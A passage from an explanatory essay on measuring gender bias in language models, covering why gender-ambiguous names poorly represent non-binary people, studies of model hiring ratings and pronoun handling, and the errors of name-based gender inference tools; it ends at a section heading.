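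In both studies, the sharpest change comes among mostly male names, and names in the middle of the scale don't stand out. Models may have learned a similar pattern from human writing. An and colleagues' sample has 88 names that are between 2 and 25 percent female, so their data could be used to test whether a model treats Logan like Luis or more like Jerre. Their straight-line coefficient can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

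## Is a name in the middle of the scale a non-binary name?

Adding Charlie and Jerre to a list of test names covers the part of the scale between Luis and Alejandra, but it doesn't add non-binary people to the test. A name's position on the scale is weak evidence of the gender identity of any one person with that name.

### What "50 percent female" describes

Charlie's female share of 51.3 percent describes a mixture of girls and boys, not any one baby, just as a school with equal numbers of girls and boys isn't a school for non-binary children.

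The records list everyone as female or male, so the figure would reveal nothing about non-binary people even if many of them were called Charlie. In January 2025 the Social Security Administration told its staff that they could no longer change a person's entry from one to the other. The agency's *Legal Names and Changes to the Numident* (2026) now allows staff to change the entry, but only to match the person's sex at birth.

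Even a name that only non-binary people had could be far from 50 percent. *Renaming Me* (Obasi, Mocarski and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 55 transgender and gender-nonconforming adults in the United States. Its gender-nonconforming group was 18 people who were non-binary, genderqueer (another broad term for identities outside woman and man) or something similar. If all the trans men were recorded as female at birth and all the trans women as male, the paper's totals imply that 15 of these 18 people were recorded as female. A name that only these 18 people had would be 83 percent female and would count as a girls' name.

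Gautam and colleagues quote an old rule from the study of names, that "inferences from names must be to the givers of these names." The near-even split for Charlie is good evidence that American parents choose the name about equally often for girls and boys.

### How many people with an ambiguous name are non-binary?

A name could still be evidence about identity if non-binary people had ambiguous names more often than other people. Suppose that 1 percent of people are non-binary, that half of them have an ambiguous name, and that 3 percent of everyone else does. In a population of 10,000, that gives:

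| | People | With an ambiguous name |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | 100 | 50 |
| Everyone else | 9,900 | 297 |
| Total | 10,000 | 347 |

Of the 347 people with an ambiguous name, 50 are non-binary, or about one in seven. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in the form of odds:

odds after = odds before × (0.50 ÷ 0.03) = (1 ÷ 99) × 16.7 = 0.17

An ambiguous name multiplies the odds that someone is non-binary by almost 17, which is strong evidence. But so few people in this example are non-binary that six in seven people with ambiguous names are still women or men. A researcher who used ambiguous names to find non-binary people would therefore find mostly women and men, and would miss the half of non-binary people whose names fall outside the band.

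The result depends heavily on how common non-binary people are in the population. *Gender identity and pronouns* (Beemyn and Goldberg, 2024) cites a 2023 survey of American college students in which more than 6 percent were trans or non-binary. Nearly 89 percent of those were non-binary, or about 5.3 percent of all respondents. Under the same assumptions about names, about 48 percent of the students with an ambiguous name would be non-binary, so guessing that such a student is non-binary would be wrong about half the time.

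### The names that people choose

The assumption that half of non-binary people have an ambiguous name is probably an overestimate. Gautam and colleagues cite Obasi and colleagues' finding that 50 percent of gender-nonconforming respondents who had changed their name used a gender-neutral one, but this was five people out of ten. Three of the others used traditionally feminine names and two used traditionally masculine ones. This surprised the researchers, who had expected more neutral names.

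Seven more people in this group had kept their birth names. At most two of those names were neutral, because only two of the group's 18 birth names were. So between five and seven of the 17 people whose current names are known had a neutral name, or 29 to 41 percent. If the fraction is a third instead of a half, the example gives one non-binary person in ten instead of one in seven. (The survey's "gender neutral" also isn't the same as a share female of 25 to 75 percent.)

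Other respondents used neutral names too. Of the people who had changed their name, six of the 18 trans-masculine respondents and two of the 15 trans-feminine respondents had chosen a neutral one. Eight of the 13 people with a new, neutral name were therefore outside the gender-nonconforming group. The numbers are small, but even in a survey with no cisgender respondents (people whose gender identity matches their sex recorded at birth), a neutral name was a poor sign that somebody was non-binary.

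LGBTQ Nation (2024) lists Charlie among the ten names that trans men chose most often in British name-change applications, alongside Noah, Daniel and Luke. Many of the men who chose Charlie presumably chose it as a man's name.

Other chosen names have no position on the scale. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) says that many Western non-binary people choose nature words or other common nouns, unusual spellings, or a single letter. Nico, a writer for the website Autostraddle, published a list of names that non-binary readers had chosen. It includes Alder, Ash, Apple and b, but also Bridget, Antonia and Alistair. The Social Security Administration leaves one-letter names out of its statistics, so they include no female share for b.

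Non-binary names vary widely. Cassian's *Nonbinary name survey results* reports more than 20,000 different names from about 11,000 responses to a 2026 survey, whereas An and colleagues' whole sample has 52 ambiguous names. The survey figure is only a rough indication, because it isn't clear whether people were entering their own names.

Official records also miss many chosen names. Of the 43 people in the American survey who gave details of a new name, 20 had not legally changed their name. In Italy, according to *Identity Values of Chosen Names in Transgender and Non-Binary Youth*, the legal process is slow and complicated.

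### Why one line isn't enough

Measuring a name inside a model, rather than in birth records, doesn't solve the problem, because vectors with very different meanings can have the same position along the gender direction and so the same femininity score.

In the earlier worked example, with g = (0.8, 0.6), the middle of the scale was about 8. Here are Charlie and two more invented vectors:

| Word or name | Vector | Score | Distance from Charlie |
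|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | (7, 4) | 8.0 | 0 |
| nonbinary | (1, 12) | 8.0 | 10 |
| windscreen | (10, 0) | 8.0 | 5 |

All three score 8.0, but for different reasons. Charlie is in the middle because the name appears in text about women and in text about men. "Nonbinary" refers to an identity that needn't be anywhere between the two ends. "Windscreen" has nothing to do with gender. To get from one of these vectors to another, you move at right angles to g, which never changes the score:

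(n + t·h) · g = n · g, if h · g = 0

Here n is any vector, h is a direction at right angles to g, and t is how far you move along h. There is only one such direction when each vector has two numbers, but there are 3,999 independent ones when it has 4,000, and moving along any of them doesn't change the score.

The way An and colleagues computed the direction makes this worse. They subtracted the midpoint of each word pair, which removes what the two words share. "Woman" and "man" both refer to people and both name a gender, so the direction contains little of what distinguishes a person from an object, or a word for a gender from a word with no gender. They acknowledge that their direction may underrepresent identities beyond female and male, and leave those identities to future work.

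A single scale from masculine to feminine also can't distinguish "both" from "neither". Suppose people rated their own femininity and masculinity separately, from 0 to 10. One person might answer 8 and 8, and another 0 and 0. The single scale records only the difference between the two ratings, which is zero for both people.

The Gender Census, a yearly online survey, invites people who experience more than one gender at a time, no gender (often called agender), or a gender that changes over time (often called genderfluid). People in the last group would need a different position on the scale on different days. In the Gender Census (2025), 61.7 percent of respondents described themselves as "nonbinary", 56.1 percent as "queer" and 39.7 percent with an answer such as "a person" or "I'm just me." Respondents could give several answers. Because they volunteered, the percentages don't describe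 any wider population, but they do suggest that even "non-binary" is too narrow a label for many people outside the two usual categories.

### Identity words that models have barely learned

In some real models, the probabilities of words such as "nonbinary" have been closer to those of random nouns than to those of words for people. Hafner and colleagues gave 16 open models, the newest from 2024, the English sentence opening "The person who has testosterone is" and similar openings that named nine other sex characteristics. They measured the probability that each model gave to "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" (a term that some Indigenous North Americans use). For comparison, they also measured the probability of 47 random nouns, including "windscreen" and "courthouse".

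No model ranked any of the five terms for trans and gender-diverse people above both "a man" and "a woman" for any of the characteristics. T5-3B, an older Google model, consistently gave all five terms, including "nonbinary", less probability than the typical random noun. Mixtral, a much larger model, did the same for "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". For example, both models gave "genderfluid" less probability than "courthouse" as a description of a person with testosterone.

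Part of this may be because the identity terms are rare. The researchers multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a word, and a rare word usually has a low probability in any sentence. They chose nouns of 9 to 13 letters, which are about as long as the identity terms but may be more common in text. A fairer test would measure how much each sentence raised a word's probability above its usual level. Even so, nouns like "courthouse" make no sense as endings, so a model should easily rate the identity terms as more likely.

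Larger models linked sex characteristics more strongly to "a man" and "a woman", with a rank correlation of 0.89 between model size and the strength of the link. Hafner and colleagues see this as evidence that models increasingly treat gender and sex as the same. They may be right, but most people with a prostate are men, so a model that accurately reflected the statistics would also strongly favor "a man". The result is better evidence that making models larger doesn't fix the problem than that it makes it worse.

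Dev and colleagues found similar gaps in older systems. They trained GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector, on English Wikipedia. The cosine similarity between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Word | Doctor | Engineer | Nurse | Stylist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| woman | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| nonbinary | 0.04 | −0.24 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

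The bottom row shows no strong link between "nonbinary" and any of the four jobs. By comparison, "man" is fairly close even to "nurse", because nurses and men are both people and appear in similar text. The low numbers for "nonbinary" therefore suggest that the system had learned almost nothing about non-binary people at work, not that it treated them fairly. A middle score on a gender scale can be misread as fairness in the same way if the model has learned little about the word.

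The absence of job stereotypes also doesn't rule out other biases. In the same vectors, the words closest to "transman" included "dishonest" and "careless". Hafner and colleagues found that their models linked terms for trans and gender-diverse people more with mental illness than with physical illness, compared with "a man". Comparing the names Liam, Charlie and Olivia would not reveal either association, because none of them is a word for an identity.

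### The same ambiguous names with different pronouns

Dev and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates an ambiguous name from a person's stated pronouns. They chose 919 names with little association with either sex and inserted them into pairs of sentences on topics such as a hospital appointment. The first sentence included a word such as "his" or "their", and BERT had to fill in the matching pronoun in the second.

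BERT predicted "he" correctly in 86 percent of cases, "she" in 79 percent and "they" in only 52 percent. It never predicted the newer pronouns "xe" and "ze", because neither was in its vocabulary. The names were the same throughout, so they can't explain the differences. A researcher who tested only the names would have had one result for all of these people and missed the much higher error rate for "they".

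The gap remains in models much newer than BERT. In tests of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Kotek and colleagues found misgendering in fewer than 5 percent of cases when a text used "he" or "she", and much more often when it used "they" or no pronoun.

Pronouns aren't a perfect sign of identity either. Among the 19 non-binary people who answered a survey by Dev and colleagues, 16 used they/them, five used she/her, three used he/him and one used xe/xem. Six used more than one set.

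### Who the scale leaves out

Birth records list non-binary, agender and genderfluid people only as female or male, so adding more names to the scale can't reveal anything about them as a group.

Trans women and men are easier to miss because most have names that look ordinary on the scale. In the survey by Obasi and colleagues, 12 of the 15 trans-feminine people with a new name used a traditionally feminine one, and 11 of the 18 trans-masculine people used a traditionally masculine one. A test that includes the name Olivia covers a trans woman called Olivia, as long as the employer or the model sees only her name. It can't show what happens if an old name on a degree certificate reveals that she is trans.

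Some identities don't fit the categories of woman, man and non-binary. Dev and colleagues mention the Jogappas of Karnataka in India, the Muxes of Oaxaca in Mexico and the Mahuwahines of Hawai'i, and argue that Western, English-language terms can't describe them accurately. Adding a third label to a dataset would put these people in one group with an American college student who is agender. The researchers consider it counterproductive to treat non-binary people as a single third category.

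Other people are misplaced on the scale or missing from it because of their names rather than their gender. A Chinese woman whose name loses its gender cue in the Latin alphabet could fall in the middle of the scale, even though neither her name in Chinese characters nor her identity is ambiguous. Studies that require a minimum name frequency leave out people with rare names.

Software may not recognize an unusual name as a name. The 19 people surveyed by Dev and colleagues tried several language tools, including one that marks people's names in a text, and described harms that could result. One example was a tool that didn't recognize "A Boyd" as a person. Respondents worried that a résumé scanner built on such a tool could reject applicants whose names it missed. That would happen before the software made any assumption about gender, so a femininity score couldn't predict it.

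For each tool, more than 84 percent of respondents could think of a bad outcome for non-binary people. Respondents described what could happen, so their answers show which harms are worth testing for, not how common they are. They were also an unusual group, since all were familiar with AI and all but two were white. Dev and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the survey worked.

Newer chatbots can write fluently about non-binary people, but they draw different complaints. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), non-binary and transgender participants said ChatGPT's answers to prompts about non-binary people were condescending and stereotypical, and reduced a non-binary person's identity to a struggle. When the prompt mentioned only "a person", some participants liked the neutral answers, while others felt that these left out non-binary people. The same objection applies to a test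 that uses the name Charlie to represent everyone who isn't clearly a woman or a man.

### When measuring perception is enough

Researchers who use a name scale can reply that they mean to measure how a model responds to the gender a name suggests, not anyone's identity. A model that sees only "Charlie" can't respond to an identity that nobody has mentioned. An and colleagues take this position. They describe their subject as perceived gender and strongly discourage using predicted gender to simplify the identities of people who share a name.

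This reply is good if the name is the model's only information about gender and the conclusion is about names. Suppose a résumé screener calls back fewer applicants named Charlie than applicants named Olivia or Liam. A non-binary Charlie would face that disadvantage, as would a woman or man named Charlie, but a non-binary Olivia would be treated like any other Olivia. The test has therefore found a disadvantage that some non-binary people face because of their name.

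Gautam and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept research on what models associate with names, and they consider it marginally acceptable to draw conclusions about gender bias from imaginary people. They reject results about real people's identities that rest only on names.

The reply fails when the text contains other information about gender, such as "they/them" under an applicant's name or membership of a non-binary professional network. The model can then respond to that information, so a result for the name alone may not apply. The reply also doesn't justify claiming that a test covers non-binary applicants just because a third of the names were ambiguous.

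The scale can fail even as a measure of perception, because a reader might see a name and assume that the person is non-binary. Imagine that a model's probabilities for Charlie are 50 percent "woman" and 50 percent "man". For River they are 20 percent "woman", 20 percent "man" and 60 percent "non-binary". P(female) ignores the third answer:

P(female) for Charlie = 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.5

P(female) for River = 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.5

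These numbers are invented, and real models may rarely assume this about a name. But researchers could find out only by including "non-binary" among the possible answers.

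## What do tests find when a person's pronouns or identity are stated?

Researchers can test how a model treats non-binary people more directly by writing "they/them" after a name or by describing the person as non-binary. These tests also show whether a single scale from masculine to feminine is enough. If a model treated non-binary people as halfway between women and men, their results should be roughly halfway too. For any outcome, such as a rating or a callback rate, define

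position = (non-binary − men) ÷ (women − men)

The position is 0 if non-binary people get the same result as men, 1 if they get the same result as women, and 0.5 if their result is exactly halfway between. A single scale is hard to defend if the position often falls outside 0 to 1, or if it moves from one end to the other when the question changes.

### The same names with three sets of pronouns

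In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo labeled each of 25 gender-ambiguous names, including Casey, Jordan and Leslie, with "(she/her)," "(he/him)" and "(they/them)" in turn. They combined all 75 versions with 120 real, anonymized résumés. Seven models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, rated each candidate's qualifications from 1 to 10, decided whether to hire, and proposed a salary.

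This is a cleaner design than comparing a list of female names with a list of male ones. Two lists never perfectly balance the age, ethnicity and class that names suggest. Suppose such associations make a model's callback rate vary between names with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 25 names on each list, they alone give the gap between the lists a standard error of

√(3² ÷ 25 + 3² ÷ 25) ≈ 0.85 points

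so a gap of 1.5 points could easily be an accident. When every name appears with every set of pronouns, each name is compared with itself and this error cancels. (It cancels completely only if the pronouns have the same effect on every name. "Jordan (he/him)" may be less surprising to a model than "Jordan (she/her)," because most Jordans are male.)

The models generally rated the non-binary candidates as the most qualified. Each model received four versions of the prompt, which gives 28 comparisons for each pair of groups.

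| Groups compared | Significant differences in rated qualification |
|---|---|
| Non-binary candidates and men | 21 of 28 |
| Women and men | 15 of 28 |
| Non-binary candidates and women | 1 of 28 |

If non-binary candidates were halfway between women and men, their difference from men would be half as large as women's and harder to detect. The tests detected it more often than they detected women's, so non-binary candidates were probably about as far from men as women were, or farther.

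Across all models, women were about 14 percent more likely than men to be hired, but non-binary candidates had no consistent advantage or disadvantage relative to men. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models may not have fully understood "they/them" on a résumé, though the pronouns did affect the qualification ratings.

Every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women lower pay than men on average. Llama 2 7B and Mistral also offered non-binary candidates less than men, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B offered them more. Llama 2 7B had the largest gap, with above-average offers going to non-binary candidates almost 16 percentage points less often than to men.

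GPT-3.5's results are the clearest evidence against using a single scale. Its qualification ratings for non-binary candidates differed significantly from those for men under all four prompts, but its salary offers to the two groups never differed significantly. Its offers to women differed from both. On a scale with men at 0 and women at 1, non-binary candidates were therefore near 0 for pay and probably above 1 for qualifications, with the same résumés.

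The design still has two weaknesses. Pronouns are not the same as identity, and some non-binary people use she/her or he/him. Stating pronouns is also a signal in itself, possibly of age or politics, and that signal may be stronger with "they/them" than with "he/him." The experiment had no version with an ambiguous name and no pronouns. Such a version would have shown whether a model treats "Jordan" like "Jordan (they/them)," as researchers assume when they use ambiguous names to represent non-binary people.

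### How employers respond to stated pronouns

*Taryn versus Taryn (she/her) versus Taryn (they/them)* (Eames, 2024) reports a University of Toronto field experiment that separated the two signals. Eames sent two fictitious résumés to each of 3,985 real job ads in six American cities. One résumé listed no pronouns. The other listed they/them two thirds of the time, and otherwise he/him or she/her to match the name. The names clearly suggested one gender, unlike Jordan or Casey.

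The positive reply rate for applicants who listed they/them was 5.4 to 5.5 percentage points lower than for applicants who listed no pronouns, and 3.6 to 3.8 points lower than for those who listed he/him or she/her. So roughly two thirds of the penalty came from the non-binary identity that "they/them" suggests, and the remaining 1.7 points or so from listing pronouns at all. The smaller part is uncertain because the difference between listing he/him or she/her and listing no pronouns was barely significant, if at all. Eames notes that identity could account for the entire penalty.

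They/them applicants did clearly worse than the she/her and he/him applicants combined. The experiment balanced applications between female and male names, so the they/them applicants would have done about as well as the combined group if employers had treated them as halfway between women and men. They must have done worse than both women and men, unless the gap between those two groups was larger than about 7 points.

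Employers penalized the same pronouns that tended to raise a candidate's qualification rating in the language models. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the employers were hiring for 15 mostly lower-skill occupations and the models were rating résumés from many industries. But they are a good reason not to assume that a model simply copies employers' behavior. The employers' penalty may be larger elsewhere in the country, since all three states in the experiment ban employment discrimination based on gender identity.

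Eames also describes a small experiment from 2023 that did use an ambiguous name. The website Business.com sent a résumé for "Taylor Williams" to 180 employers, half with they/them below the name and half without pronouns. The version without pronouns attracted 9 percent more interest. The language model study lacks this comparison, which suggests that an ambiguous name alone and stated they/them pronouns get different treatment. The evidence is weak, because even if "9 percent" means nine percentage points, the difference is about eight replies with 90 applications per version.

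### Stated identities and hidden ones

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) gave Claude 2.0 yes-or-no questions about 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or make a job offer. "Yes" was always the better answer for the person. The prompts came in two versions, both of which included non-binary people. Some stated the person's age, race and gender, with "non-binary" as one of three genders. Others stated the age but replaced race and gender with a name and matching pronouns.

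The researchers measured how much each characteristic changed the log-odds of "yes," compared with a 60-year-old white man. A score of 1 would raise a 50 percent chance of "yes" to 73 percent. Claude 2.0 favored women and non-binary people over men, whether the prompt stated a person's gender or indicated it through a name and pronouns. For non-binary people, the effect was smaller with names and pronouns.

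The names may be part of the reason. A language model suggested ten first names for each combination of race and gender. When human raters saw only the names, they recognized the non-binary names as non-binary 39 percent of the time, compared with at least 90 percent for the female and male names. The test itself paired the names with pronouns, so its results can't show what effect the names would have had alone.

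Tamkin and colleagues speculate that Claude 2.0 had overgeneralized from training examples meant to counter racism and sexism. If so, a stated label might trigger favorable treatment that a person would not get when the same identity is less obvious. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) tested this idea on 14 models, some of them much newer than Claude 2.0. In each of 100 everyday dilemmas, the models chose between two options, one of which was better for a particular person in the story. They chose first without any demographic information, then again after either seeing a label such as "woman, Asian" or solving a logic puzzle that revealed the same facts.

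The researchers calculated how often the information moved a decision in the person's favor and subtracted how often it moved one against. This table shows the net result with stated labels, in percentage points, for four of the newer models and for the average. (One of the 14 models gave too few usable answers to count.)

| Model | Men | Women | Non-binary people | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
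| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2.8 | −1.4 | +2.7 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +8.2 | +13.1 | +13.3 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | +13.5 | +7.5 | +3.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −8.2 | −1.9 | −5.2 | 0.5 |
| Average of 13 models | +0.5 | +2.8 | +3.1 | 1.1 |

Non-binary people were between women and men in four of the 13 models, above both in six, below both in two, and tied with women in one. If the order were random, they would be in the middle in about four models. They were also in the middle in four models on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles they were in the middle in nine, which is more than chance would usually produce, but it is hard to see why a scale from women to men would appear only on the hardest puzzles.

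The figures for single models are imprecise. Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead for non-binary people over women is 4.1 points, about equal to its standard error. The model's position of 3.9 looks large mostly because the gap between women and men is small.

A second question in the same study, which asked whether each labeled person could be the character in the story, gives stronger evidence. In the 64 dilemmas where that character behaves badly, the models answered yes for an average of 57.2 percent of the men, 57.2 percent of the non-binary people and 51.7 percent of the women. The average position of non-binary people was thus 0 on this question, the same as men, compared with 1.1, close to women, when the models decided what should happen to someone.

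Hiding the label behind a puzzle worsened the treatment of all three groups. With the hardest puzzles, decisions against the person became 4.4 points more common, while decisions in the person's favor rose by only 0.9 points. The average net result fell to −2.7 for men, −0.9 for women and −0.5 for non-binary people. The models nearly always solved the puzzles and so identified the person's group. Shafiei and colleagues argue that labels resemble the fairness tests used in training and so prompt more careful answers. Their control experiment supports this for the leading models, but in smaller models, having to solve a puzzle explained most of the change. A test with stated identities can therefore make a model look fairer than it would be to a non-binary person whose identity it has to infer.

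### Do models use the pronouns they are given?

A model can favor non-binary candidates and still call them "he." An older test, MISGENDERED, states a person's pronouns and then asks a model to fill in a blank in a sentence about that person. The models in the original study filled in "he" or "she" forms correctly 75.9 percent of the time, "they" forms 31.0 percent, and newer pronouns such as "xe" 7.6 percent. Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, repeated the test on five models in July 2025, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers.

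| Model | he | she | they | xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 96.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 88.8 | 64.4 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 46.5 |

Four of the five models were more accurate for "they" than for "he" or "she." DeepSeek-V3's low scores probably came from trouble with the task's format, since giving it a few worked examples raised its accuracy to 77.9 percent for "he" and 99.7 percent for "they."

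Filling in a blank is easier for models than writing freely. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, gave 22 models the beginning of a text with one of 11 sets of pronouns and checked whether the continuation used the same set. The two best models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, did so 75 and 73 percent of the time. Some continuations failed because they contained no pronouns, not because they misgendered anyone. Almost half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's continuations had none.

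When the prompt gave no gender, as in "My friend is a doctor," none of the models used a newer pronoun. In prompts about occupations, "they" rarely made up more than 10 percent of the pronouns. Claude Sonnet 4 handled "they" almost perfectly in the fill-in test, but when it wasn't given a pronoun, it wrote "she" 72 percent of the time, "he" 26 percent and "they" 2 percent.

The researchers also put different pronouns into math problems, and the stronger models solved about as many problems with "xe" as with "he." They averaged their seven measures into one index, on which GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 were among the top models, while GPT-2 and Llama 2 did poorly.

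The index is of little use for locating non-binary people relative to women and men, because it measures how much results vary between pronouns and not which pronouns do better. Some of its parts also reward being consistently bad. The score for pronoun use is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + σ ÷ μ)

where μ is the average accuracy over the 11 sets of pronouns and σ is the standard deviation. A model that is right 20 percent of the time with every set has σ = 0 and gets a perfect score of 1. A model that is always right with ten sets and right 60 percent of the time with the eleventh gets 0.89, although it is better for everyone. Shan and colleagues report the accuracies as well, and those are much more informative.

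### Names and pronouns that seem to disagree

Tang and colleagues also reversed their test by giving models a sentence with a name and a pronoun, such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often," and asking whether the person was most likely male, female or non-binary. For newer pronouns, the correct answer was always "non-binary." The table shows how often models gave that answer with each type of name.

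| Model | Male name | Female name | Neutral name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.3% | 97.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.6% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 65.7% | 97.7% | 100% |

In the last three models, a male name often overrode the pronoun, but a female name rarely did. A test that used only neutral names would not have shown this difference, and many non-binary people don't have neutral names.

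The test relies on a version of the assumption that ambiguous names are non-binary names. It classifies a newer pronoun with a neutral name as "matched" and the same pronoun with a male or female name as a mismatch. It also treats "he" as proof that someone is male. When "he" appeared with a female name, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the person as male only 41.7 percent of the time, and the test counted its other answers as errors. Some non-binary people use "he," so at least some of those answers could have been reasonable.

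ChatGPT also links non-binary people with ambiguous names when it invents characters. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, it wrote 40 stories each about a man, a woman, a non-binary person and "a person." Of the 40 non-binary characters, 37 were called Alex, Taylor, Jordan, Jamie, Casey, Avery or Riley. Most of the gender-nonconforming people surveyed by Obasi and colleagues did not have ambiguous names, so ChatGPT exaggerates a real tendency. An ambiguous name is a much weaker sign that a character is non-binary, since six of the male characters were also called Alex.

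The non-binary characters also had distinct plots, rather than a blend of the men's and women's. Male characters often struggled with unemployment and female characters with money, while non-binary characters dealt with being misgendered (13 mentions) or wanted to promote inclusion. In the stories about "a person," ChatGPT used "she" for 22 characters, "he" for 15 and no pronoun for three, so it apparently never used "they" unless the prompt said the character was non-binary.

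### People who share a place on the scale

Most of these tests use one label, "non-binary," or one set of pronouns for a varied group. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) is an exception. It used more than 40 self-descriptions besides "woman" and "man," including "agender," "nonbinary man," "nonbinary woman" and "genderfluid." A nonbinary man and a nonbinary woman might well belong at different points between masculine and feminine, and an average for "non-binary people" can't show whether a model treats the two differently.

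The scale also puts a trans woman called Olivia and a cisgender woman called Olivia at the same point. Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, treat transgender and cisgender people alike when the text states the difference. In one experiment the models had to assign positive and negative words to "transgender" or "cisgender." The bias score was

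(share of "transgender" words that were negative) + (share of "cisgender" words that were positive) − 1

which is 0 if there is no pattern and 1 if every negative word goes to "transgender" and every positive one to "cisgender." The score was above zero in most categories, in both English and Spanish, and most consistently for words about appearance, risk and truthfulness. The same models showed no bias when the researchers asked them about it directly. Some of the association with risk may come from texts about dangers that trans people face, so it doesn't have to mean that the models represent trans people as dangerous.

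In the second experiment, the models had to choose which of two patients, one transgender and one cisgender, would get a single medical appointment. They were given only each patient's name, age, sex assigned at birth and gender identity. The OpenAI and Gemini models chose the transgender patient more often for HIV tests, tests for other sexually transmitted infections, and mental health care. Most of the seven models chose the cisgender patient more often for gynecology and prostate examinations. Because the models had to pick someone, even a slight preference could produce a large gap. When the researchers added equally urgent symptoms for both patients, the differences shrank but didn't disappear.

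Some of the models' explanations contained medical mistakes. For example, Llama 3 70B did not select a trans patient for a transvaginal ultrasound, and its explanation relied on the mistaken assumption that gender-affirming care had made the examination unnecessary.

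## What goes wrong when an audit infers gender from names?

The tests so far used invented applicants, so the researchers could decide each one's gender. A fairness audit checks whether a working system's results differ between groups of real people, and often nobody has recorded those people's gender. Auditors can then use software that labels each person female or male from their first name. Most of the labels are right, but errors are much more common in some groups than in others. These errors can make a large difference in treatment look small, or hide it completely.

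### Who gets the wrong label

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, checked such software against people's own answers. They emailed authors of articles in sociology, economics and communication journals and asked about their gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. About 14 percent, or 19,924 people, replied. The researchers then ran the authors' published names through four inference tools. The most popular, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6 percent of the people it labeled.

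| Group | People | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10,656 | about 1.9% |
| Women | 7,540 | about 6.6% |
| Transgender people | 97 | 57% |
| Non-binary people | 150 | 100% |

(The paper's text gives only the ratio between women's and men's error rates, which is 3.5. The two percentages here follow from that ratio, the group sizes and the overall rate. The text also mentions 139 non-binary scholars, while the chart has 150.)

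Non-binary people are less than 1 percent of this sample but account for about a sixth of the errors. The non-binary and transgender groups overlap, and non-binary people account for 92 percent of the errors among transgender people. The tool was wrong for only about one in ten of the trans scholars who were not non-binary. That is four or five people, so the rate is very rough, but it fits the earlier finding that most trans women and men have names that look ordinary on the scale.

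The tool also mislabeled 43 percent of Chinese women, compared with 13 percent of Chinese men. Chinese names lose gender cues when written in the Latin alphabet. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of two Mandarin names, one masculine and one feminine, that both become "Wei."

Researchers sometimes try to avoid errors by accepting only labels to which the software assigns high confidence. Lockhart and colleagues repeated their analysis with a 99 percent confidence threshold, and large differences between groups remained. They caution that the overall error rate will vary across populations, but expect the rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, to be more stable.

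### Why more data wouldn't fix it

Lockhart and colleagues write that genderize.io misgenders non-binary people "by design." This design is easiest to see in a tool with published methods, such as the one Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore (2023) describe in *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*. They combined 36 public sources covering more than 500,000 names from over 150 countries. They assume that each name has one cultural consensus, either female or male, and that each source reports it correctly with some probability. They then estimate z, the probability that the consensus is female.

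For example, let three sources each be right 90 percent of the time, and let two of them list a name as female and one as male. Then

z = (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.9

The first product is the chance of getting these three reports if the consensus is female, and the last is the chance if it is male. The remaining 0.1 is the probability of "male," so no probability is left for anything else. More sources would change z but wouldn't add a third possibility. A z of 0.5 means the sources disagree about which of the two labels fits.

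The standard accuracy check can't reveal this problem. Van Buskirk and colleagues tested their method on three datasets, one of which came from a survey that asked academics for their gender. Fewer than 1 percent chose "Other identity" or declined to say, and the researchers left these people out of the test. The accuracy therefore describes only people for whom one of the two labels could be right.

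For those people, accuracy depends mostly on the name. The method's label matched the recorded gender for about 99 percent of people with common, strongly gendered names, who made up 76 to 88 percent of each dataset. For names that are weakly gendered everywhere, such as Leslie and Kim, the match rate was only about 70 percent. Four commercial services did about as well overall. The researchers conclude that these tools are already close to the best accuracy that names allow. If 42 percent of people called Leslie belong to the less common gender for that name, a tool that gives every Leslie the same label will be wrong for at least 42 percent of them.

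Van Buskirk and colleagues consider name-based gender classification reliable enough for research, while Lockhart and colleagues urge caution and sometimes advise against using it. Both found overall error rates of about 4 or 5 percent, but they disagree about how much it matters who is mislabeled.

### How wrong labels shrink a gap

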